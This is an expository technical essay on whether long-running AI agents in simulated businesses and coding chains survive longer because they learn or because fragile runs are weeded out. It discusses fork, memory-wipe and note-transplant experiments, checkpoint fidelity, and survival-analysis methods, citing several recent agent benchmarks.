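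Experience from earlier tasks did not make the agents more successful on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 1.7 and 0.3 percentage points of their results in fresh sessions, and DeepSeek v4 Pro did 5.9 points worse. But all three models wrote 20% to 60% less, and on coding tasks they opened 24% to 32% fewer files because they already knew the code. So the agents learned within a run, which reduced the effort a task took without making failure less likely.

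Keeping the history also made results less consistent. GPT-5.4's average success on coding tasks fell by only 0.2 points, but the chance that all three runs of a task succeeded fell by 7.6 points, probably because each session built up its own history, which helped with some tasks and hurt with others. If so, long sessions add run frailty even when the average stays the same.

For example, one agent wrote a script that fetched contacts but stopped after 130 records, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Across the three models, runs whose scripts had this kind of fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. Froger and colleagues did not assign the scripts at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

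When the agents could keep up to a million tokens of history instead of 200,000, all three still did worse on coding tasks than in fresh sessions, by 4.3 to 15.1 points.

Other experiments are more encouraging about specially designed memories. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) compares versions of a system that predicts what will happen next in an agent's task, so that the agent can work faster. On two benchmarks, versions that stored their wrong predictions became clearly more accurate than a version without memory after about 40 tasks. This learning curve has a proper control, but it measures prediction accuracy rather than task completion.

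Experience can help or hurt an agent, depending on what it keeps in memory. *Evo-Memory* (2025) reports success rates of up to 94% for agents that revise their memories as they go. The best results came when hard tasks preceded easy ones. Simpler memory systems did worse when they stored failed attempts along with successful ones.

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from a memory system that combines skills learned from earlier tasks with a checklist of the current task's unfinished goals. The system raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on a simulated customer-service benchmark from 58.3% to 76.1%. The baseline was the agent without the system, so the gain includes the checklist's effect as well as any benefit from experience.

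Training can also change how well an agent uses its history. Froger and colleagues trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter model on sequences of assistant tasks in long sessions, and another on the same kind of tasks one at a time. They then tested both on coding, which neither had practised. Both copies succeeded less often when they kept their history than when it was wiped, but the drop was 6.0 percentage points for the copy trained in long sessions and 21.9 for the other. The copy trained in long sessions also ran more tests on its code, about 2.7 rounds per task compared with 1.1.

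## Which tests would separate the two explanations, and what depends on the answer?

To tell learning from selection, an experimenter has to change something about a surviving run and see whether its chances of survival change. For example, erasing an agent's notes should do little harm if the run survived because of a good supplier, but a lot if it survived because of what the agent wrote down. Such experiments are practical because an experimenter can save, copy and restart a simulated shop.

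The predictions below use the earlier population, in which half the runs have a hazard of 0.01 a day and half have 0.20. A run that has reached day 30 has a 74% chance of surviving another 30 days, compared with 37% for a fresh run. In the learning case, all runs are identical and each run's hazard follows the pooled curve of the mixed population, so the two cases produce the same pattern of failures. The agents in the learning case store what they learn in their context or notes.

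| Test | Worlds differ from the start | Every run learns | Early luck decides (acquired frailty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork runs at day 5 and follow the copies for 10 days | 90% of copies survive for some runs, 14% for others | 69% survive for every run | 90% for some runs, 14% for others |
| Wipe the agent's memory at day 30, keep its world and wait 30 days | 74% survive | 37% survive | 74% if the luck is in the world, less if it is in the notes |
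| Give a day-30 survivor's notes to a fresh run in a new world and wait 30 days | 37% survive | 74% survive | 37% if the luck is in the world, more if it is in the notes |
| Repeat each world from day 0 for 30 days | 74% survive in some worlds, almost none in others | 37% survive in every world | 37% survive in every world |
| Record minor errors | Error rates differ between runs but stay steady within each | The error rate falls within each run | The error rate rises in some runs and falls in others |

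Acquired frailty gives the same result as fixed frailty in the fork test and the same result as learning in the repeated worlds, so no single test is enough. If copies of one run tend to end the same way but repeats of one world do not, the differences in frailty must have developed during the run.

### Forking a run

To fork a run, an experimenter restores a saved state and lets several copies continue from it. The copies share the run's supplier, cash and notes, so they also share any frailty it has acquired. Repeating a task from the beginning doesn't keep frailty the same, because each repeat draws new run frailty.

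Forking early is better because 28% of the survivors at day 5 are fragile, while by day 30, 99.7% are robust and there are almost no differences left to find. If each run were forked into ten copies at day 5, selection predicts that about nine copies of a robust run and one copy of a fragile run would last until day 15. If every run had learned equally, about seven copies of each would last. Differences between runs would account for 56% of the variance in survival under selection and none of it under learning.

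A spread between runs shows that they differ by day 5, but they may differ because some agents learned more than others. Forking the same run at several ages helps, because it shows how that run's own hazard changes. But the experimenter must choose the runs before knowing which will survive. In the earlier example, runs sign with a good or bad supplier by luck, and signing makes them no safer on average. Someone who forked only the eventual survivors would still find that nearly all had become safer, and might credit learning.

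Few researchers have forked agents partway through a run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found one paper that restored a working state and continued the same agent, and the other found three. In robotics, *RESCUE* (2026) starts four copies from each saved state of a robot and its controlling model, and increases this to 16 when it is unclear whether the robot can still recover.

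Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a method that could show when an agent acquired its frailty. The method resamples one of the agent's decisions and continues the run from there many times. But resampling an early decision also resamples every later one, so an irrelevant early step can seem to have caused the failure. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which resampling still changes the outcome. In a simulated shop, this might be the day the agent chose its supplier. So far Shah has validated the method only on synthetic examples with known causes. Macar (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applies a similar idea to a model's written reasoning, regenerating the rest of the text from chosen points.

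#### Do the copies match the original?

A saved state may leave out part of the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored states from a test in which the agent's tools failed at random, then compared each copy with the original run. They used a fixed set of actions instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Nine of 24 copies diverged when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 of 24 diverged when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools failed. Saving that position removed the differences.

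Five copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the error. Such agreement could also ruin a fork test, because copies of a run that all meet the same tool failures will tend to survive or fail together, which looks like frailty. After checking that a copy can reproduce the original, the experimenter should give each copy new random numbers for future events. Features fixed at the start, such as which suppliers are honest, should stay the same.

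Saving and restoring states can be quick. In *RippleCP* (2026), which forks coding agents, restoring an agent's files and transcript took an average of 9.7 seconds over 106 branches. These checkpoints leave out running programs, so they would not suit every task. Running the copies is usually the most resource-intensive part of a fork test.

### Wiping the agent's memory

For a wipe test, an experimenter takes runs that have reached day 30, picks half at random, and erases those agents' context and notes but leaves the shops unchanged. With 20 runs in each half, the difference between 74% and 37% would be about two and a half standard errors. These 40 runs are far fewer than the 100 or so needed to detect frailty from the spread of failure times.

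Wiping an agent's memory removes its outstanding orders as well as what it has learned, and losing the orders alone could make the business fail. A short factual handover listing stock, cash and orders would reduce this problem. The wipe also gives the model less to read, which may improve its accuracy and hide the effect of losing what it had learned. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list one possible control, which is to replace the history with irrelevant text of the same length.

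Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) come close to a wipe test in *ChainSWE*. They gave seven models chains of related bugs to fix in the same codebase. In one condition the agent kept its conversation history from one bug to the next, and in another a fresh agent took over the altered code for each new bug. Chains continued after a failed fix, so weak runs did not drop out.

Agents fixed 36.9% of the bugs when they kept their conversation and 36.5% when they started fresh, so clearing the conversation made almost no difference on average. But when Jin and colleagues replaced all earlier fixes with correct ones, fresh agents fixed 58.9%. The agents' earlier fixes had left code that made later bugs harder to fix, and clearing the conversation did not change that code. Part of the gap between 36.5% and 58.9% may come from tests that rely on details the earlier bug reports never mentioned.

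GPT-5.5 did benefit from its memory. On the third bug of a chain, it succeeded 37.8% of the time with its earlier conversation and 28.2% without it. On the first bug, when it had nothing to remember, the two rates were nearly equal. Learning within a run should produce this pattern. But GPT-5.5 still did worse on later bugs than on the first, so its memory made up for only part of the drop.

Agents on long tasks often replace their history with a summary to save space, which removes part of their memory. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect at 197 such points. At each one, they restored the same state and let the agent continue nine times with the full history and nine times with the summary. The summary lowered the success rate at 47 of the 197 points, but by more than 50 percentage points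 at only 11. It made the agent take longer at 151.

With nine continuations in each condition, the standard error of a difference can be as large as 24 points, so some of the smaller drops are probably due to chance. A complete wipe could also do more harm than the summaries did, since they were meant to keep the important information and the agents could often look up the rest in the apps they were using.

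Experimenters also need to know where an agent keeps its memory. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the harness deletes old messages when the context gets too long, which happened 1,495 times in 90 runs. But Fan and colleagues let each agent keep up to 20 notes outside its context, and the harness doesn't delete these. A wipe test would have to erase both the notes and the context.

### Moving notes and repeating worlds

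The same notes would make a transplant test easy, because an experimenter could copy them into a fresh run. Ideally, the experimenter would try this in both the old world and a new one, since a list of fraudulent suppliers is useful in the world it came from but may be worthless elsewhere. If the notes help only in the old world, the agent has learned facts about that world. If they also help in new ones, it has probably learned something more general about running a shop.

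A survivor's notes may also be good by luck. One agent might happen to write a reliable script on the first day while another writes a faulty one, and each might keep using its script. To check for this, the experimenter could copy notes from all runs, including those that later fail, on a fixed early day. The notes should help on average if agents learn, but if the differences are only luck, some notes will help and others will hurt.

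Running an agent repeatedly on the same world seed tests whether some worlds are more dangerous from the start. If half the worlds are robust and half fragile, two runs in the same world both survive 30 days 27% of the time, compared with 14% if the world makes no difference. Results that use each seed only once can't show this. In *AhaBench* (2026), Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ran a simulated business five times, recovering in three runs and going bankrupt in two. The seed changed from run to run, so the cause could be either the world or the agent.

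*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) simulated a supply chain with a fire at the supplier's plant and repeated each of three seeds. Four copies of GPT-6 Luna each managed one company. The paper reports the ratio of variation in each company's orders to variation in customer demand. For the supplier, this ratio was 8 in one run and 134 in another with the same seed, while the averages for the three seeds were closer, at 71, 50 and 61. In this small sample, most of the variation came from the agents' choices rather than the seed, although the ratio measures instability rather than failure.

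In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) did more runs, but all in the same world. They ran each of 15 models ten times as the manager of an online shop, and differences between runs of the same model accounted for 35.2% of the variation in final net worth. These differences must have developed during the runs, because the runs shared a world seed. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that finding out how much the world matters would take more seeds. *Business Arena* can also restore the marketplace together with the agent's files, so it would be a good place to try the fork and wipe tests.

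### Several errors in each run

A run fails only once, but small mistakes that the agent later corrects can provide several events per run. Honoré (1993) proved in *Identification Results for Duration Models with Multiple Spells* that several events per unit can reveal how the hazard changes, without the conditions on frailty that single events require.

To see why, let Z be a run's frailty for small mistakes, and let h(t) be the baseline hazard t days after the start or after the last mistake, with H(t) the area under it. Consider the gap before the first mistake and the gap between the first and second, and suppose they are independent for a given Z. The probability that the first gap ends at about t and the second lasts longer than u is proportional to

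h(t) × average of Z × exp(−Z × (H(t) + H(u))).

The probability that the first gap lasts longer than t and the second ends at about u is the same expression with h(u) in front instead of h(t). Dividing the earlier probability by this one cancels the frailty, whatever its distribution, and leaves h(t)/h(u).

For example, suppose t is 2 days and u is 10 days. If half the runs make mistakes at a constant rate of 0.01 a day and half at 0.20, each of the two patterns occurs in about 14 of 1,000 runs. If all runs are identical and the hazard falls along the pooled curve after each mistake, the numbers are 37 and 15. An analyst could not tell these cases apart from the first gaps alone.

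METR's repeated runs don't allow this comparison because, as Zhao points out, both runs of a task have the same length, so t = u and the ratio is always 1. Forked business runs allow it if the experimenter records when each copy fails. Copies of the same run share their frailty at the fork, so comparing early and late failures shows how the hazard changes afterwards. Frailty that a copy acquires after the fork could still confound the result.

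For small mistakes, the ratio measures how risk changes with time since the last mistake. Learning over a whole run should instead make later gaps between mistakes longer than earlier ones. If each run's error rate is steady, a later gap is just as likely to be shorter than an earlier one as longer. The same is true in Pólya's model, but real agents are unlikely to match its exact balance.

Mistakes that cause more mistakes are a bigger problem, because the gaps are then no longer independent. Honoré also covers cases in which the length of one gap affects the next, but these cases require more information. Picchio, an economist at Tilburg University, explains that researchers then need measured characteristics that vary between units and are unrelated to the hidden differences. An experimenter could create such a characteristic by randomly varying agents' starting cash. Even then, the result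 would concern small mistakes, which may not predict bankruptcy.

### Keep, reset or copy?

Under either explanation, it is better to keep a run that has reached day 30 than to replace it with a fresh one, since it is twice as likely to last another 30 days. The explanations differ in what they predict if an operator clears the agent's memory to save money or remove clutter. The run still has about a 74% chance of lasting another 30 days if its robustness comes from its supplier and cash, but the chance falls to 37% if it comes from what the agent learned and stored in its context. If the operator instead moves the agent and its notes to a new shop, the chance is 37% if the robustness came from the old shop and up to 74% if it came from the notes.

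About 48% of new runs would fail a ten-day trial, and those that passed would have a 64% chance of lasting another 30 days. Both explanations predict this if the survivors continue in the same shop. But if the trial takes place in a simulation and only the agent and its notes move to a real business, the trial helps only if the run's robustness comes from the agent or its notes. If selection is the explanation, an operator might also find a quicker way to detect fragile runs, such as placing a small test order with each supplier, but such a check could not replace experience if agents need time to learn.

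Copying a survivor's complete state gives every copy the same prospects as the original. If selection explains the apparent decline in hazard, the copies also share the risk that the original is fragile. Suppose an operator makes ten copies of one run at day 5. Under either explanation, about seven should survive the next ten days on average. Under selection, there is a 6.5% chance that all ten fail. If instead every run has learned equally and the copies fail independently, the chance is less than one in 100,000. Copying several different survivors is therefore safer than copying one.

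Forecasts beyond the longest run also depend on the explanation. In the two-type population, a run at day 30 has a 5% chance of lasting another 300 days, because its hazard is unlikely to fall below 0.01. Under the Weibull curve fitted at days 10 and 30, the hazard keeps falling and the chance is 23%. If agents were learning, the hazard might keep falling or might level off once they had little left to learn, and thirty days of failure records aren't enough to tell which.

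### Splitting a long plan among fresh agents

An argument from the economics of AI agents shows how a fitted shape can mislead. Suppose an agent completes half of all 40-hour tasks, and a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.7 describes its results. The curve gives it a 16% chance of completing a 160-hour plan. According to the argument, splitting the plan among ten fresh agents lowers the chance of success, because each one starts again at a high hazard. Each has a 69% chance of completing its 16 hours, so the chance that all ten succeed is only 2.6%. Having one agent keep retrying the whole plan would be better, since the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 83%.

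This calculation treats the fitted shape as a property of the run, but shapes of this size were estimated from METR's task suite, where differences between tasks can produce them. If each plan has its own constant hazard, splitting it among ten agents leaves the total risk unchanged, and the chance of success stays at 16%. Retrying also helps less, because a hard plan is hard on every attempt, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds falls from 83% to 56%.

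If the hazard rises during a task, splitting the plan among several agents helps. With k = 2, which is within the range that Zhao estimated for the strongest agents, ten agents sharing the plan would succeed 44% of the time, as often as one agent would on a 51-hour plan. This estimate ignores mistakes in handing over the work, which could remove much of the benefit.

If the decline comes from run frailty, the pessimistic figure of 2.6% could still be right even without any learning. Each fresh agent would have its own level of frailty, so the plan would need good luck with ten agents instead of one. An operator could then improve the odds by checking each agent's early work and replacing the fragile runs. But if the hazard fell because agents learned, replacing them would throw away the experience that made them safer.
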